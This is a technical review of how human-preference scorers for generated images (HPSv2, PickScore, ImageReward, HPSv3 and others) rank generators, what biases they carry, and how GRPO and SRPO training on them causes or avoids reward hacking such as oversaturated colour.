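People rank SD3.5 Large Turbo second, but HPSv2 places it just below Stable Diffusion 2.1. Taken at face value, this is a severe reversal, because the Elo gap between the two models implies that people would choose SD3.5 Large Turbo 86% of the time.

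The problem may be the images, though. LAION-Aesthetics, MPS and plain CLIP similarity also rated SD3.5 Large Turbo below Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SD3.5 Large Turbo had the worst FID of the nine. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, HPSv2 scored SD3.5-Large-Turbo a full point above Stable Diffusion 1.5 and level with other recent generators. Fast "turbo" models need different settings from ordinary models, and the wrong settings would make the images worse. The leaderboard's voters judged a separate set of images, so their ratings would not reflect such a mistake.

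Playground v2.5 is a more convincing case. LAION-Aesthetics, ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS all rank it first, while people rank it fourth. Its Elo rating implies that people would choose FLUX.1-dev over it 62% of the time, but HPSv2 scores Playground 0.82 points higher, which predicts that 69% would choose Playground. Playground's developers concentrated on aesthetic quality, so the scorers may overrate the look they aimed for. The difference in prompts could also explain this result, since COCO captions describe everyday scenes and the leaderboard uses its own prompts. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, HPSv2 rated Playground and FLUX.1-dev equal.

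PickScore may also have reversed the order of two models in Ba and colleagues' test, where it gave SDXL a slightly higher average than FLUX.1-schnell. HPSv2 and ImageReward both ranked FLUX.1-schnell higher, and without human votes on those images, we can't tell which scorers were right.

### How weak generators keep correlations high

The older scorers still rank whole generators fairly well. Ma and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between HPSv2's ranking and the human one, on the same benchmark where HPSv2 gave three good generators identical scores. PickScore's correlation was 0.81. The WACV paper reports 0.83 for HPSv2 on PartiPrompts, a collection of varied test prompts.

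Averaging over many prompts is part of the explanation, because it cancels errors on individual images. The choice of generators also matters. Spearman's correlation includes easy placements as well as hard ones, so a few weak generators can raise it greatly.

Take a benchmark of 11 generators, the number in Ma and colleagues' benchmark, and suppose that five of them are good and six are weaker. An imaginary scorer puts all six weaker generators in the correct order and below the good ones, but it orders the five good ones at random. The squared rank differences among five randomly ordered items add up to 20 on average, so the expected correlation is

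ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (11 × 120) = 0.91

The scorer does not distinguish among the good generators, yet its correlation is higher than HPSv2's 0.87. Even if it ranked the five good generators in exactly reverse order, the sum of squared rank differences would be only 40 and the correlation would be 0.82. A benchmark result of 0.87 is therefore compatible with a scorer that bunches the top generators together, and even with one that partly reverses their order.

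The nine generators in the WACV paper show the same effect in real data. They form 36 pairs. HPSv2 orders 20 of the 21 pairs that include one of the three weakest generators correctly, but only 9 of the 15 pairs among the other six. The rank correlation changes accordingly:

| Generators included | Spearman correlation of HPSv2 with human ratings |
|---|---|
| All nine | 0.68 |
| Without the three weakest | 0.20 |
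| Without SD3.5 Large Turbo | 0.93 |
| Without the three weakest and SD3.5 Large Turbo | 0.70 |

Removing the weak generators lowers the correlation whether or not the doubtful SD3.5 Large Turbo images are included. The last figure is based on only five generators, and it falls below 1 only because Playground moves from third place to first. Small benchmarks of good generators are therefore too unstable to settle the question, while larger ones usually include weak generators that make the scorer look better.

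The 0.83 on PartiPrompts is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from comparing only four generators: SDXL, Kandinsky 2, Würstchen and Karlo. HPSv2 ranks them in the same order as people do, so its Spearman correlation is 1. The published 0.83 matches the square of the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks. Four generators can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random scorer would get the order right about 4% of the time. None of the four is newer than 2023, and their human win rates ranged from 29% to 70%, so the comparison is little evidence of how well HPSv2 ranks recent generators of similar quality.

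### Outdated training images as a cause

Bunching and lost accuracy are to be expected from a scorer trained on old images. The newest generator in HPDv2 is Stable Diffusion 2.0. The second version of Pick-a-Pic is larger, with 851,293 pairs, but *FestDPO* (2026) describes its images as coming from the same families of generators as the first. A scorer whose training data has no pairs of excellent images cannot learn from it why people prefer one such image to another.

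A simplified scorer shows how this happens. Suppose it adds up two qualities, freedom from obvious faults (x₁) and natural lighting (x₂):

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

When the scorer trains on a preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − P) × Δ

where P is the probability that the scorer gave to the preferred image, and Δ is that image's lead in the quality concerned. If early generators all have equally poor lighting, Δ is zero for lighting in every pair, and w₂ never changes. Training might end with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1. For a pair in which one image has a mangled hand and the other doesn't, with a difference of 1 in x₁, the scorer predicts an 88% preference. For two faultless images that differ by 1 in lighting, it predicts 52.5%, however strongly people feel about the difference.

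Real scorers are less simple, since fine-tuning also changes the features themselves, and early images did vary somewhat in lighting. Ma and colleagues' training experiments provide a better test. They trained one vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on different preference datasets, and also trained CLIP-H on their new data. Together with HPSv2, which is CLIP-H trained on HPDv2, the results allow a comparison of data and model on the HPDv3 test:

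| Base model | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 65.3% (HPSv2) | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6% | 76.9% |

A much larger model trained on older pairs from HPDv2 scored only 1.3 points higher than HPSv2. The same model scored 63.4% when trained on ImageReward's data and 64.9% when trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the weak result was not specific to HPDv2. Outdated training data can therefore hold back even a strong model. Parthasarathy and colleagues also found that size alone is not enough. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward predicted overall preference better than the general vision-language models Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Pixtral, although GPT-4o outperformed all six.

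New data didn't help CLIP-H, which was slightly less accurate than HPSv2, so something about the model must also limit it. Input size is probably not the main factor, because the scorer in *DRM* did much better on this test with 256-pixel images. CLIP's smaller capacity or its contrastive training could be responsible. Ma and colleagues also used the same training settings for every model, which may have suited Qwen2-VL better than CLIP.

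Newer images explain only part of the 10-point gain for Qwen2-VL-7B. The new data include 1.5 million pairs, including parts of the older datasets, and share generators and annotators with the HPDv3 test. The model trained on the new data also did better on old images, beating the version trained on each older dataset by 1 to 3 points on that dataset's own test. More and cleaner pairs probably account for about that much of the gain, leaving roughly 7 points for newer images and the similarity between training and test pairs.

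Ban and colleagues' new scorer was trained on much more recent data than any of these, with votes from April 2025 to June 2026 covering more than 100 generators. With checklists for both requested and unwanted content, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the FLUX.2-dev version trained on this scorer to the original in 64.2% of comparisons, against 58.1% for the version trained on PickScore. GPT-5.4 reversed the order, with 56.1% for the new scorer and 61.1% for PickScore. Judged by these two models, a 27-billion-parameter scorer trained on recent votes was not a clearly better reward than PickScore, a CLIP-based scorer from 2023.

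## Biases and shortcuts in what the older scorers reward

A scorer trained on old images may fail to separate two good pictures, or may score one much higher for a reason unrelated to quality, such as its subject, an attractive face or warm colours. As generators improve, differences in quality shrink while these biases stay the same size, so they decide more comparisons. Pairwise accuracy can hide these biases, because the people who labelled the test pairs may share them. Researchers look for them by scoring large art collections, editing one feature of an image at a time, and pushing a generator towards higher scores to see what it produces.

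### Whose taste LAION-Aesthetics learned

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION predictor on about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored 4.5 or higher, and on some 330,000 artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. In each collection, they compared images above and below a score of 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality. Only about 625,000 of the web images reach it.

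| WikiArt genre | Works | Median score | Works at 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 (11.7%) |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 (4.9%) |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 (3.8%) |
| Nude paintings | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Illustrations | 1,902 | 5.36 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

No abstract painting scored 6 or higher. Among individual artists, 208 of 214 works by the French cityscape painter Edouard Cortès passed the cutoff, as did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Works by Cortès and Blanchard may account for much of the cityscapes' lead. Impressionist works had about the same median as realist ones (5.89 and 5.87), so the predictor seems to reward recognisable scenes more than photographic accuracy.

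Only 177 of the museum's 249,351 images scored 6.5 or higher, most of them oil paintings and Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian work did. Taylor and colleagues see this as a reflection of western taste. But no Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 either, and that department had the lowest median score of any, at 4.29. Many of the low-scoring departments hold mainly three-dimensional objects, so part of the gap probably comes from the medium rather than the culture, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge.

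For the web images, they measured whether words for groups of people appeared more often than chance in the captions of images scoring above the cutoff. "Woman" and "women" were the most over-represented of the terms tested, appearing in 15,706 captions. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented, and "transgender" appeared in only nine captions. The predictor doesn't read captions, so it must be responding to something in the pictures, perhaps women themselves or the style of professional portraits, since many of the top-scoring images come from websites where photographers show their work.

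The people who supplied the ratings fit this pattern. Between 2002 and 2012, members of an English-language website rated the contest photographs in the training data. The generated images had 294 raters, all AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos. Contest photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. Voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures, but the training used only each picture's average mark. The audit did not retrain the predictor on other people's ratings, so the link between these raters and the predictor's scores is an inference.

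### Pictures that are meant to look bad

A user may want a blurred, gloomy or clashing picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether scorers allow for this. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request effects that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite, and each scorer compared the two using the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with human ones, decided which image fitted that prompt better.

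| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |

The deliberately unattractive image was usually the right answer, so a scorer that always chose it would have high accuracy. The last column, the area under the ROC curve, corrects for this because guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of right answers. The scorers rank in nearly the same order on this measure as they do on accuracy.

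CLIP and BLIP usually chose correctly, so the prompts were not too complicated for this kind of encoder. Preference training removed much of CLIP's penalty for added detail, but it seems to have introduced a penalty for looks that people generally dislike, even when the prompt asks for them. The comparison is approximate because PickScore and HPS v2.1 start from a larger CLIP than the one tested here.

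The result was similar for emotions. Guo and colleagues edited happy images to show anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt described anger, BLIP scored the angry version higher 96% of the time, compared with 70% for HPSv2 and 55% for ImageReward.

Guo and colleagues accept that the scorers predict average taste, as their makers intended. They object to training generators on that taste, because it can override what a user asks for. They tested a version of FLUX trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP similarity. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the image it made from the ordinary prompt.

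### Attractive faces

Some biases come directly from the raters. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. All the faces were described as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other, even when the instructions mentioned only image fidelity and quality, and more strongly when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

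The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any other attribute with HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and MPS (0.49). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotators followed instructions about prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics showed no such pattern, so the bias probably came from the preference data.

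If people really do choose the more attractive face, a scorer that predicts their choice is right to favour it, except when the prompt describes something else. Mannering and colleagues generated faces from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised them with ReNO, which adjusts the random noise an image starts from without changing the generator's weights. Raising the HPS v2.1 score of images from the generator PixArt-α also raised their attractiveness, as estimated by a separate classifier, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

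### Race and gender under optimisation

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Bias at the End of the Score* to test whether scorers push images towards particular groups of people. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", which didn't mention race or gender, they searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black woman. They then adjusted the noise to raise a scorer's output. A classifier estimated the subject's race before and after the adjustment by comparing the image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of photographs of people who had reported their own race.

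After images of Black subjects were optimised with HPSv2, the classifier labelled 86.1% of them as White. The figure was 80.5% with ImageReward and 32.8% with CLIP similarity. A control that only increased fine detail gave 10.4%, so the optimisation method explains little of the change. PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics were below the control, at 8.0% and 5.7%.

The classifier's reliance on CLIP is a weakness, because optimising against a CLIP-based scorer might change the embedding more than the person's visible appearance. But a shared encoder is unlikely to explain the result, since PickScore also uses CLIP and had little effect, while ImageReward uses BLIP and had a large one. In a separate test on sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender, HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest".

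Optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects, the largest increase of any scorer tested. This may be because PickScore learned from people who were making pictures for themselves, but Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test that.

### Skin tone in real photographs

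*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) appears to contradict these findings. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in photographs of 210 real faces in small steps, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The prompt was always "a photo". With LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, the unaltered photograph scored near the top, and a change in either direction lowered the score. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount. Xu concludes that the main effect is a preference for fidelity to the original picture, not for a skin tone.

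When Xu ran the same test on 54 generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On real faces, the effect was about a sixth as large and went in the opposite direction. Audits that use only generated faces, including much of the work by Abdel Magid and colleagues, can therefore mislead.

The title of Xu's paper is broader than its results, because the fidelity pattern holds for only two of the four scorers:

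| Scorer | Black subjects classified as White after optimisation (Abdel Magid and colleagues) | Average fall in score when skin lightness changes (Xu, real faces) | Skin change with the higher score (Xu, real faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | −0.0008 (a slight rise) | Lighter, by 0.0022 |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 0.012, not clearly above zero | No clear direction |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 0.088 | No clear direction |
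| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.7% | 0.074 | Lighter, by 0.032 |

The two scorers that fit Xu's account are the same two that rarely changed Black subjects into White ones. The studies roughly agree on these scorers.

Xu calls HPSv2's response negligible, but it may only look small because of the units. If Xu used a version of HPSv2 without the usual factor of 100, the advantage for lighter skin would be 0.22 points on the usual scale, which is not obviously small. When Xu used HPSv2 to pick the best of four versions of each real face, its choices shifted measurably towards lighter skin. This shift is in the same direction as Abdel Magid and colleagues' result, but far weaker.

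The two studies also test different things. Xu compares each photograph with edited copies of itself, so a preference for the original cannot show whether one person's photograph scores higher than another's. Abdel Magid and colleagues let the optimiser change hair, facial features and everything else at once, and many of their prompts named an occupation, so any of these could have caused the strong effect they found for ImageReward. Xu says that the skin-tone results neither confirm nor refute the earlier study, which seems right. Together, the studies support a claim that HPSv2 and ImageReward show racial bias during optimisation, but not that the older scorers do in general.

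### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Many recent projects train generators with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied to current image generators. It rescales scores within a group of images for one prompt, as Yu and Lu's training did, to give each image an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to images with positive advantages and lowers it for steps that led to images with negative ones. Most versions also limit the size of each update and penalise the generator for moving far from its original behaviour.

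Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores were. The invented example below has two groups of eight images, and every gap between scores in the second group is 100 times as large as in the first.

| Image | Score in a bunched group | Score in a well-separated group | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.01 | 20.03 | −1.63 |
| 2 | 22.02 | 21.03 | −0.82 |
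| 3 | 22.02 | 21.03 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 22.03 | 22.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 22.03 | 22.03 | 0 |
| 6 | 22.04 | 23.03 | +0.82 |
| 7 | 22.04 | 23.03 | +0.82 |
| 8 | 22.05 | 24.03 | +1.63 |

Both groups have a mean of 22.03, but the standard deviation is 0.0122 in the first and 1.22 in the second. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages identical, so it trains equally hard on both groups. Yet on PickScore's scale, the gap between the best and worst images corresponds to a predicted preference for the best image of 51% in the first group and 98% in the second.

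If the tiny gaps were random errors, they would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias would not. Suppose the scorer adds 0.01 to image 4's score for stronger colour. The image's advantage rises from 0 to about 0.7 in the bunched group but only to about 0.007 in the other. When scores otherwise differ little, colour largely determines what the generator learns, and it pushes the generator in the same direction on every prompt.

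Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this the illusory advantage. They write that the size of the training update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. This is true only if the gaps between scores stay fixed while the standard deviation shrinks. In practice the two shrink together, as in the table, so a group with tightly bunched scores produces an update about as large as any other group's, when it should produce a much smaller one.

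### Oversaturated colour and lost variety

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO in groups of eight, using HPSv2 as the reward model. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. The model's score on UniGenBench, the team's own test of how well images follow prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8.

Despite the oversaturation, the HPSv2-trained generator's average scores rose on other older scorers, from 22.42 to 22.62 on PickScore, 1.27 to 1.34 on ImageReward and 6.13 to 6.20 on LAION-Aesthetics. Checking one old scorer with another is therefore a weak safeguard against reward hacking. Adding CLIP similarity to the reward reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it, even though CLIP similarity alone had made SD3.5-Turbo collapse in Ba and colleagues' experiment.

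The failure also takes other forms. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a classification that separates exaggerated style from deformed content. In *Flow-GRPO*, training on PickScore without a penalty for drifting from the original generator made the images much less varied, though measured image quality did not fall. Adding the penalty prevented the loss of variety. Newer scorers are also vulnerable to reward hacking, though Ma and colleagues saw less of it with HPSv3 than with three older scorers.

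### Comparing images in pairs

Wang and colleagues propose replacing scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

win rate = comparisons won / (G − 1)

Pref-GRPO compares the images in a group in pairs. A group of eight images forms 28 pairs, and the extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With this method, FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score rose to 69.5, and the researchers saw no drift in colour.

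Win rates do not by themselves remove the illusory advantage. In the bunched group above, the worst image would win none of its seven comparisons and the best would win all of them, although their scores are almost equal. GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which gives advantages from about −1.4 to +1.7. It matters more whether the model that compares the pairs gets the order right.

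An experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training FLUX.1-dev:

| Reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model that compares images directly | 69.46 |

UnifiedReward is a scorer built on a vision-language model. Converting its scores into win rates gained 0.7 points, and switching to the comparison model gained another 5.1, so most of the measured improvement came from the better model. The change to relative comparison may still help with stability. Wang and colleagues call it the key stabilising factor because the conversion alone visibly reduced the dark tint that UnifiedReward had caused.

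Bunched scores may not be the only cause of reward hacking. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changed the clipping rule, the part of GRPO that limits each update, and kept image quality stable at a score where ordinary GRPO had badly degraded it.

### Training on CLIP-based scorers without hacking them

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that the older scorers can train a modern generator safely. Three of the researchers also worked on *Pref-GRPO*. They describe a known colour bias in each scorer: HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. Their method, SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), tries to cancel such biases by scoring the same image with two prompts. One prompt begins with a desired quality, such as "Realistic photo",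 and the other with an unwanted one, such as "CG Render". The reward is the difference:

reward = f(x) · C₁ − f(x) · C₂ = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

Here f(x) is the image embedding, and C₁ and C₂ are the embeddings of the two prompts. If a red tint adds 0.01 to the score with each prompt, the subtraction removes it, but a bias that is stronger with one prompt would remain.

SRPO uses the scorer's gradients directly and does not need GRPO. Earlier gradient methods adjusted only the last few denoising steps, which mainly affect texture and colour. SRPO can also train the early steps, because it adds known noise to a finished image and can then recover a clear picture even from a very noisy stage. When the researchers trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels with PickScore, annotators found much more oversaturation, smoothing and missing detail.

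Shen and colleagues used several methods to train FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2.1 as the reward. Annotators then rated images for 500 prompts, and the last three columns show the percentage of images rated excellent.

| Training method | Mean HPS v2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
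| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| SRPO without the subtraction | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Every method that raised the HPS v2.1 score lowered the overall human rating, while SRPO left the score unchanged and greatly improved the rating. The version without the subtraction did worse than the original generator, so access to the early steps was not enough.

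Shen and colleagues also trained with PickScore and plain CLIP similarity and saw no reward hacking with either, though CLIP brought only limited gains. They judged this from their own images, and the human study covers only HPS v2.1. Even so, the results show that an older scorer's encoders can hold useful information about realism that its ordinary score misses. The ordinary score may still be unsafe to maximise, because SRPO maximises a different quantity.

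## Vision-language models with a score head: HPSv3 and HPSv3++

In August 2025, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP altogether with HPSv3, which reads the image and the prompt with a vision-language model. It ranks 76.9% of the HPDv3 test pairs correctly, 11.6 points more than HPSv2. The gain needed both new training data and a large model, since a small version of the same vision-language model reached only 66.3% with the same data. A successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds pairs of images from the newer generator Qwen-Image and reaches 86.7%, though some of that gain may come from recognising which generator made an image.

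### From an image and a prompt to a score

HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, which joins an image encoder to a language model of about seven billion parameters. Given a 1024 by 1024 picture and the prompt "a lake at dawn", HPSv3 first shrinks the picture to 448 by 448 pixels. Ma and colleagues also report keeping each picture's aspect ratio, so for pictures that aren't square, 448 by 448 is probably the approximate number of pixels, not the exact shape.

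The image encoder cuts the copy into 14-pixel patches, as CLIP-H does, but the copy is larger, so it yields 32 rows of 32 patches. After encoding them, Qwen2-VL merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector, which leaves 256 visual tokens for the language model.

| | CLIP-H at 224 pixels | Qwen2-VL at 448 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the copy | 50,176 | 200,704 |
| Patches in the image encoder | 256 | 1,024 |
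| Shortest repeat that survives from a 1024-pixel original | 9.1 pixels | 4.6 pixels |
| Image vectors available for comparison with the prompt | 1 | 256 |

The language model therefore receives the same number of visual tokens as CLIP-H has patches. Each token covers the same area of the original picture, but with four times as many pixels. CLIP-H also condenses its patches into a single embedding before it compares the image with the prompt, while Qwen2-VL's language model processes all 256 tokens together with the prompt.

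A score head then turns the language model's internal state into two numbers, a mean and a spread. The example in Ma and colleagues' code documentation uses the mean as the score and ignores the spread.

Training adjusted every parameter, including those of the image encoder. It made two passes through 1.5 million pairs on 48 A800 GPUs, whereas PickScore trained in less than an hour on eight GPUs.

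### Scores with a spread

People sometimes disagree about a pair, and some labels are simply wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss punishes a scorer heavily when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Ma and colleagues soften this by treating each score r as uncertain, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of mean μ and spread σ. The predicted preference is the average of the usual formula over all the values that the two scores might take:

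P(A preferred to B) = E[sigmoid(r_A − r_B)], where r_A ~ N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B ~ N(μ_B, σ_B)

Suppose image A has a mean of 10 and image B a mean of 8. The gap is always 2, but the prediction depends on the spread:

| Spread of each score | P(A preferred to B) | Penalty if people chose A | Penalty if people chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 88.1% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 86.2% | 0.15 | 1.98 |
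| 2 | 72.6% | 0.32 | 1.29 |

A wide spread raises the penalty slightly when the label agrees with the prediction and lowers it much more when it doesn't. With this gap, a spread of 2 gives a lower average penalty than no spread if fewer than about 81% of labels favour A. The model can therefore learn wide spreads for images whose labels it can't predict well. With the ordinary loss, it could reduce the penalty for such images only by moving the two scores closer together, which would also change how each image compares with every other image.

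The spread never changes which image the model ranks higher. The sigmoid is symmetric around zero, so P is above 50% whenever A has the higher mean, whatever the two spreads are. The new loss can therefore raise accuracy only by making training less sensitive to doubtful labels.

### How Ma and colleagues built HPDv3

HPDv3 contains 1.08 million images and 1.17 million preference pairs. It includes about 328,000 images from HPDv2 and pictures from newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Kolors, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Infinity. It also includes 57,759 photographs from the web and 331,955 Midjourney images from Discord, where users had picked a favourite from each set of four.

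Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair newly annotated for HPDv3. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs, and each annotator had to match the artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Having several judgments per pair gives HPDv3 an advantage over Pick-a-Pic, where each label is one user's click. It also raises the maximum accuracy a scorer can reach, since one that predicts the majority choice could in principle match nearly every label.

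Annotators may still have disagreed on many of the labeled pairs. Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%, but according to their code documentation, this figure reflects the annotators' measured ability, not how the votes split. The documentation gives an example pair with 12 votes for one image, 7 for the other, and a confidence of 0.99999. Training treats such a pair as a clear win, although more than a third of the annotators chose the other image.

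The photographs are meant to give the scorer examples of very good pictures. Ma and colleagues started with about five million and used an aesthetic predictor to choose among them. They found that the public LAION predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, which fits the audit of its scores on museum collections, so they retrained a similar network, still one of the older designs, on 20,000 newly annotated images. They discarded every photograph that the retrained network scored below 4.0 and then chose the highest-scoring ones in each category.

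A vision-language model wrote a caption for each chosen photograph, and generators made competing images from that caption. The photograph has an advantage in these pairs because the caption was written to describe it. A scorer trained on these pairs could learn that photographs usually win, which would help on the HPDv3 test but not when both images are generated.

The annotation guideline asked people to weigh detail, text, artistry and aesthetics together, and not to judge by the match with the prompt alone. In two examples that Ma and colleagues give, annotators took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds. Such quick overall judgements probably depend more on visual appeal than on the details of a long prompt. HPSv3 can also favour visual appeal over the prompt. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt asks for black-and-white film, but HPSv3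 scored a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. That gap predicts that 84% of people would choose the colour image.

### Accuracy on pairs and on whole generators

HPSv3's lead over the older scorers is large only on its own test:

| Test set | HPSv3 | Best older scorer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 67.5% (MPS) | −0.7 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.8% | 70.5% (PickScore) | 2.3 |
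| HPDv2 | 85.4% | 83.5% (MPS) | 1.9 |
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 65.6% (PickScore) | 11.3 |

Ma and colleagues report a 19.3% improvement over HPSv2 on HPDv3, but their table works out to a gain of 11.6 percentage points, or 17.8% in relative terms.

The test has 14,400 pairs, so its sampling error is only about 0.35 points and the lead is not due to chance. But HPSv3 has an advantage on this test because its training pairs share generators and annotators with the test pairs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) lists results on a different benchmark, MM-RewardBench2. On that benchmark's text-to-image pairs, which neither team collected, HPSv3 scores 60.2% and PickScore 58.6%, a lead of 1.6 points compared with 11.3 on the first test.

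HPSv3's ranking of image generators has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2. Ma and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of generator pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Their value of 0.8222 matches 37/45, which ten generators would give if 41 of the 45 pairs were in the right order and four were not. With so few generators, the 0.07 gap between the two Spearman correlations is fragile.

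HPSv3 separates the three generators that HPSv2 scored identically, giving FLUX.1-dev 10.43, Playground v2.5 10.27 and Infinity 10.26. But the gaps are small, and even the largest corresponds to a predicted 54% of people choosing FLUX.1-dev over Infinity.

Lower in the ranking, HPSv3 gives SDXL 8.20 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 5.31, a gap that predicts a 95% preference for SDXL. The public leaderboard ratings in the WACV paper instead predict a 58% preference for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The leaderboard used different pictures, so HPSv3 may be right about the ones it scored, but the two predictions are very far apart.

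Ma and colleagues also tested HPSv3 for selecting images. Their procedure, Chain-of-Human-Preference, first uses a scorer to choose the best of four generators for a prompt. It then generates a batch of images, keeps the highest-scoring one, adds noise to it, and generates new versions from the result, for four rounds. When people compared final images for 100 prompts, they preferred the ones selected with HPSv3 over those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time. Small differences between scorers add up because the procedure uses the scorer at every stage.

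### What changing the base model shows

HPSv3 differs from HPSv2 in its data, its base model, its input size and its loss. An experiment in which Ma and colleagues trained different base models under the same conditions helps to separate them:

| Base model and loss | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, with spread | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
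| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary loss | 66.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, with spread | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The new loss contributed little. It added 0.6 points on HPDv3, 0.1 on HPDv2 and 0.7 on ImageReward. The gain of 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic would make sense, since single clicks are the noisiest labels, but with 500 test examples it could also be chance. (Ma and colleagues give this gain as 2.88%, which matches neither the difference in points nor the relative gain of 3.1%.)

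As the results for different training datasets showed, neither the new pairs nor the 7B model helped much without the other. The most informative comparison is between the two sizes of Qwen2-VL, which used the same 448-pixel input, training pairs and loss, and have image encoders of the same size. They differ mainly in the language model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters in the smaller version and 7.6 billion in the larger. The larger version was 10.6 points more accurate on HPDv3. The smaller one beat CLIP-H by only 2.8 points, despite a larger input, more parameters and a different kind of pretraining. So a larger input does little by itself, and model capacity is the best-supported explanation for most of the 13.4-point gap between CLIP-H and Qwen2-VL-7B.

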